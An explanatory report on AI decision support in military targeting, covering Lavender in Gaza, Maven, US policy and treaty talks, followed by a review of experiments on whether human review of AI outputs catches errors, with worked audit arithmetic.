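The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that compiles a list of names appears to fall outside it, because the program carries no explosives and a pilot or artillery crew attacks separately, perhaps days later. Even if officials treated the program as part of a weapon, it would count only as semi-autonomous, because that category allows a weapon to point out potential targets to an operator who decides whether to attack.

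The software can still largely determine whom a force attacks. Suppose it scores 100,000 people and lists 1,000, and officers approve 950. The officers formally selected every target, but they never looked at the other 99,000 people and might not have thought of most of the 950 without the list. The directive's test does not measure this influence.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Officials tend to apply the existing definition to drones and munitions, although its wording concerns what a system does. The proposed definition would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that sends drones to attack. It would still exclude a program whose proposals a person approves.

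A bill in the House of Representatives would go further by requiring guidelines for AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording resembles the influence test in Colorado's law on automated decisions, and it would cover target lists. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

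The Senate's version concentrates on human control. It would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and define some of what that involves, including supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

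### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The officers described a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

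According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to use the lists without examining why the software had chosen each person. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the human added only a "stamp of approval".

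At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, it wrongly included about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The true error rate may also have been higher or lower. The sources said commanders changed the score needed to mark someone as a militant, and lowering it would normally let in more mistakes.

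Checking that a target is male could catch very few errors. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Most of these people were presumably men. If 5% of the people marked by mistake were women and the officers caught every one, the check would reduce the errors per 1,000 names from 100 to 95.

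A strike could miss its target even when the army had identified the person correctly. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The sources said the person had sometimes left by the time the bomb fell, so the strike killed only the family. They also said that in the first weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

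The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition, and that commanders assess proportionality for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

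Part of this reply is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. The two can differ, as they did for the recruiters who glanced at red-rated candidates. The military's denial that AI identifies militants is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer in charge of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown militants from their similarity to known ones. The officer added that people still made the decisions. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 independently reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike.

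The claims of 20-second reviews and a 10% error rate come from anonymous sources. No outsider has examined the software, its approval logs or the sample used to calculate the error rate, so it is unclear how common these quick reviews were or how long they continued. But six people with direct knowledge gave broadly consistent accounts, which is substantial evidence that such reviews took place.

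### Maven and the war in Iran

The main US counterpart began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. It has grown into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence on one map and helps staff turn a detected object into a proposed target. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said people checked the proposals. In a trial a year earlier, AI had often done worse than human planners at recommending an order of attack or a choice of weapon.

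Bloomberg also reported figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. These figures are too old to describe the current software, but they are rare public evidence of how such a system performs outside the conditions in which it is reliable.

Maven's appeal is the labour it saves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the corps had used it with about 20 people to match a targeting cell of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In May 2025, when the system had more than 20,000 users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. CSIS reports that the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it a more permanent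 place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

The 2026 war with Iran drew attention to the speed of such tools. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* discusses claims that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and describes that pace as beyond what people could manage alone. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department had used AI decision support widely to plan strikes. He said planners now ask software which targets to attack and with what, a choice that used to involve many specialists who checked one another's work.

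The number of strikes is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. Planners can prepare target files months before a war. Even reviewing all 1,000 targets on the day of the strikes, at 30 minutes each, would have taken 500 hours, or about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. A large military has enough staff to do that. There is no public information on whether US forces did anything similar, or on Maven's error rates in the war.

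The Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reports that, according to a defence official, staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it which to strike first, and people would vet the answer. The official disclosed this while the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an Iranian school, but the timing is not evidence that AI proposed the school as a target.

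Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may well be true in the directive's sense, but the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was also a human making a decision.

### What a commander must do

ABC 17 News reports that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but places no other explicit limits on where they may use AI in choosing targets. The ordinary rules on attacks apply, and the fullest statement of them is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified it, but both accept its core principles as binding customary law.

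The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. It does not define doubt as a percentage, so a commander cannot decide from a score alone whether an attack is lawful. Even a score that accurately predicts a label may not show that someone is a lawful target, because the label may cover people who are not. According to one of the Lavender sources, the people who trained the program had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

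Commanders must also take precautions, which include doing "everything feasible" to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A platoon under fire may have only seconds to decide, while an officer planning to bomb a house at night may have hours, as well as drone footage and phone records that would show whether the targeted man is there. Ignoring all of that evidence when it was available is hard to defend. A force that generates more targets than its staff can check has also created much of its own time pressure, and it could slow down or assign more people.

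Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A recommendation about a person's identity provides only a small part of what this assessment requires. If there is a 90% chance that a man is a fighter and an independent 60% chance that he is at home, a bomb dropped on his home has only a 54% chance of hitting a fighter. The family upstairs is almost certainly there, and the commander has to weigh the uncertain advantage against their lives. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths cannot replace this judgement, although it could be lawful as an upper limit if somebody still assessed each strike below it.

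An approval shows that someone agreed to an attack, but not what they knew, what they could have found out, or whether they weighed the harm to civilians. Automation bias makes approval even weaker evidence of careful review, because an officer may believe the software has already verified the target. Whether a commander acted lawfully depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so an attack that kills civilians by mistake can be lawful if the commander took every feasible precaution.

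### Whether machine advice can protect civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make attacks more accurate. The White House memorandum says that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This is plausible, because software could detect children in hours of footage that a tired analyst would skim, or flag that a building is on a list of protected sites. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after watching an aid worker for hours and misreading his movements.

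A lower error rate protects civilians only if the number of attacks does not rise enough to offset it. Suppose a force attacks 100 targets and 10% are mistakes, which makes 10 wrong attacks. If new software halves the error rate to 5% but lets the force attack 1,000 targets, there are 50 wrong attacks. More attacks may end a war sooner, but that is a claim about strategy rather than the software's accuracy.

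There is little public evidence to settle the question. Armed forces do not publish their recommendations and approvals alongside the outcomes, as hurricane forecasters do with their forecasts, and it may be impossible to establish who was in a destroyed building. The Senate's proposed records of target selection and repository of failures and near misses would give investigators some evidence.

### Treaty proposals and the UN talks

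The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. It would limit the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and require that a person be able to intervene. When software only advises, the ICRC wants militaries to use it to support human judgement, not replace it.

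Many governments also want binding rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's expert group in September 2025. Australia was not among them. The UK's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases give commanders more discretion than "meaningful control" does, which suits governments that want the human role to depend on the weapon and the situation. None of the phrases specifies how long a person must look at a target or what they must check.

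No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The expert group has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its mandate was to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few opponents can prevent an agreement, and the United States and Russia have long resisted a treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further consultations in New York, where no state has a veto.

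A treaty might not cover systems like Lavender. The group's draft text describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks, which excludes a system that lists targets for officers to approve. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. For these, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". That would cover Lavender, but it might also stop a force from using image recognition to find a tank in open desert, where the danger to civilians is small.

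### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI companies have tried to set limits through their contracts. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

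Google accepted a looser arrangement in April. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also states that the Pentagon should not use the models in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

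The government's case has some force, because elected officials and military commanders, not software suppliers, are accountable for a war. Commanders also can't base plans on a tool that its maker might switch off. But "any lawful use" offers little reassurance while the law has no specific rules for AI in targeting and the Pentagon is rewriting its own directive.

According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic's red line in the dispute concerned weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. That does not rule out software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer approves them.

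## Experiments on what makes human review work

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds and a loan officer who studies a file for ten minutes can both satisfy a rule that a person must decide. Hundreds of experiments have measured what people add to a model's output. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. A few ways of organising review seem to help, but there is little evidence for others. An override rate alone doesn't reliably show whether review works.

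### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results bear directly on human review. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

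The experiments scored performance in different ways. To compare them, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores. These are the pooled differences, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

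Which row matters depends on the alternative to a person working with AI. If the law rules out automation, a person would otherwise decide alone, and AI help is a clear gain. If an organisation could let the software decide, adding a person lowers accuracy on average. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination of person and AI, because it picks the better of two noisy results after the event, and that result may be better partly by luck.

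The task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving a loan, recalling a patient or accepting a target. Combinations gained 0.19 when people created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, although that estimate is compatible with no gain.

Relative ability mattered more. Combinations gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, while people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging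 when to trust themselves. If so, as models improve, there will be more tasks where people with AI help do worse than the AI alone.

The 2026 figures need more caution. AI agents found, read and coded the 420 papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, so the loss of 0.35 depends on a small part of the data.

### Green's case for proving that review works

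A law that relies on human reviewers may do harm if they often fail to improve on the model. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

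Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who adopt a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief, who had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the arrest on sloppy investigative work. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who trusted it. Green finds a related evasion in the Loomis ruling on sentencing. If a risk score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about its accuracy.

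Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to publish a report explaining why the tool suits the decision and giving evidence that staff can oversee it. Researchers would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. If the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, software could do most of the work. If only one of those conditions holds, people would decide alone unless research showed that the tool helped them.

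People can evidently oversee some tools, which is a good reply to parts of this argument. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's child-protection staff corrected many of their tool's errors. Other research on the same office, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), found that staff narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone.

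The burden of proof is also one-sided, because an agency must justify the algorithm but not the unaided decisions of the officials it would assist. Those officials continue to make mistakes while the agency gathers evidence. In the Colorado child-protection trial, the score helped to prevent injuries, so such a delay would probably have led to some children being injured. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, workers recruited online for small paid tasks benefited less from AI than other participants did. An agency that starts with laboratory tests on such workers could therefore reject a tool that professionals would use well.

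These findings don't justify a law that assumes review works. Running a randomised trial like Colorado's when the tool is introduced would meet most of Green's demand without withholding the tool from everyone.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory model

Lawmakers often expect reviewers to catch discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this on 1,411 bank and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

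The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants, who solved sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

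The warning made little difference, as professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Professionals working without a model slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model produced a bias against women and against Italians.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the models recommended:

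| | Professionals' choices | Model's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100, generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved, generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Sums solved, fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals without a model did about as well as those with one, at 109.1 and 59.1, and no better than random selection. Those given the generic model therefore ignored enough of its advice to lose its accuracy, but followed enough to take on its bias. The models' advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers built and tested them on the same 528 applicants. Participants also earned more by following the discriminatory advice, which is realistic but weakens the experiment as a test of whether people can resist such advice. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

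### Admissions scores that vary by chance

College admissions officers seemed much harder to sway. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022. They built two similarly accurate models, one trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

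Where the scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. The officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically. But the experiment can't quite rule out an effect of one point, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

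The result also does not show that the officers were correcting the models. They may have weighed the score sensibly, or they may have paid it little attention, in which case it did not harm their decisions but helped little. The university had also described the score as a rough guide to which files to read early, so officers had less reason to defer to it than to a recommendation.

### Errors that people and software share

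Reviewers are most useful when they catch the software's worst mistakes. But in a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to Lee and colleagues. Adding a human made people more willing to use the system but made its decisions less accurate.

Face recognition suggests one way this can happen. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above a threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each from one of four commercial systems. Nine pairs were false matches at different security settings, and three were true matches. The volunteers did not see the software's verdict.

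Reviewers missed 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of settings, where the software wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. They missed 21% in the strictest range, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A stricter threshold removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves the pairs who look most alike to both people and software.

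The strict setting is still much safer. In a million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which these reviewers would miss roughly 85. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 10, of which they would miss about two. But the share of errors that reviewers catch (*c* in the earlier formula) falls along with the model's error rate (*e*), which makes it even harder for a reviewer to improve a good model.

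The same volunteers rejected a third of the true matches, so *w*, the share of correct outputs wrongly changed, was 33%. With *c* at 79%, review would reduce total errors only if more than about 30% of reported matches were false. Edakoth and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so the break-even point in practice is probably lower.

Reviewers also missed nearly twice as many false matches from some of the four systems as from others, although all four were similarly accurate. An agency that plans to rely on reviewers should therefore test how well they catch each system's errors before buying one.

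### Judging first and showing uncertainty

One remedy is to make reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's output. Green, though sceptical of oversight in general, cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions with algorithms. However, many of the dermatology physicians who saw a language model's sources still gave up correct answers, even though they had first answered alone. Recording initial judgements also lets an organisation count how often the output changed a reviewer's mind, and how often the change was for the better.

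Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty takes fewer resources. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, recommends confidence scores. The evidence that this helps is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing either confidence scores or explanations. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it compared different experiments, so other differences between them may be responsible. Physicians benefited in the trial that gave them an accuracy rating for each recommendation.

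A likely reason for the difference is that a confidence score helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. If nearly every score is 95%, the scores don't help the reviewer find errors. An organisation can check this before showing anyone the scores, by grouping past outputs by score and counting how many in each group were right.

### Limiting caseloads

The argument for capping the number of cases per reviewer is mostly arithmetic. If a proper review takes five minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, the limit is 72 cases a day. An office that sends the same person 500 a day has in effect decided that most will not get a proper review, even if its policy requires one.

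A cap makes careful review possible but does not ensure it. The volunteers in the face recognition study had no time limit, yet most finished the 12 pairs within 10 minutes, or under 50 seconds a pair. They still missed a fifth of the hardest false matches. More time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to gather evidence that isn't already on the screen, such as by finding a document or phoning the applicant.

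### What an override rate hides

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that this encourages overrides without asking whether they are right. The override rate *o* combines good and bad changes:

*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A single rate can therefore describe very different reviewers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewer A looks for errors carefully, while reviewer B overrides every tenth case at random:

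| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Correct outputs changed | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 40 | 180 |

An audit of overrides alone would reveal B's 90 bad changes but not the 90 errors that B accepted. Finding those also requires auditing a random sample of agreements. If auditors drew 100 of B's 900 agreements, they could expect to find about 10 errors, which would suggest roughly 90 in all. The auditors should judge each case without seeing what the model or the reviewer decided, or they may repeat the same mistake.

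Audits should also compare outcomes between groups. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and an auditor could not have seen this from any single override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both the model and the combined human-model decisions for bias.

### A planted-error test

In an audit, someone has to work out the right answer afterwards. A planted-error test avoids this by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal work. Closed cases whose outcome is certain are a good source of these. The organisation must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on the reviewer's decisions about them.

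Suppose a benefits office plants 100 wrong recommendations and 300 correct ones over several months. Reviewers catch 60 of the wrong ones and change 9 of the correct ones, so the estimates are *c* = 60% and *w* = 3%. The standard error of an estimated share *c* from *n* cases is

√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true share of errors caught is probably between 50% and 70%. By the same calculation, *w* is probably between about 1% and 5%. Narrowing the first interval to 5 percentage points on either side would take about 370 planted errors.

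The test makes the override rate informative. Suppose reviewers override 6% of 10,000 ordinary recommendations. Rearranging the formula for *o* gives the model's error rate:

*e* = (*o* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*) = (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.60 − 0.03) = 5.3%.

On these estimates, about 526 recommendations were wrong. Reviewers corrected 316 of them but also changed 284 that were right, leaving 494 errors. A manager who saw only the 600 overrides might think that review was removing hundreds of errors, when it reduced the total by only 32. The uncertainty in *w* alone is large enough that review could have increased the number of errors.

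The test gives each reviewer too few errors to rank individuals. If ten reviewers each saw ten planted errors, one who caught six could have a true rate from about 30% to 85%. The interval for the whole office may also be too narrow. If the 100 errors were ten versions of each of ten mistakes, reviewers who noticed one version would tend to notice the others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 among versions of the same mistake, the variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 47–73%.

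Planting the wrong errors is a larger danger. Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues caught 91.5% of the false matches from the loose settings and 79% of those from the strict ones. An agency that used a strict setting but planted the easier errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers who meet a planted error every hour may also stay more alert than those who meet a real one every month, so the test should add as few errors as it can while still giving a precise enough result.

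### Choosing which cases people see

The earlier formula favours sending people only the cases that the model is likely to get wrong. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this some support. Combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This too is a comparison between experiments, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance.

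It is difficult to choose the right cases for human review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent a person every answer with a score below 0.99 would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one setup and 41.0% in another. An office with 10,000 cases would have 90 reviews under the first setup and 4,100 under the second. Part of the gap comes from how the software extracted the score, which an office that bought such a system might never learn. In some setups, the software may have taken the score from a point before the model gave its final answer.

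Another approach is to run several setups and have people review only the cases where the setups disagree. All eight setups gave the same answer to 908 questions, and 191 of those answers differed from the human coders' label. The standard setup made about 365 errors, so more than half of them would never have reached a reviewer. Accuracy was 79.0% on the agreed questions, compared with 69.6% on the full set, which could have made the unreviewed answers look safer than they were.

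Any such rule therefore needs a check on the cases it does not flag. A random sample of 100 of the 908 agreed questions would have contained about 21 errors, enough to reveal the problem with a small fraction of the work of reviewing everything.
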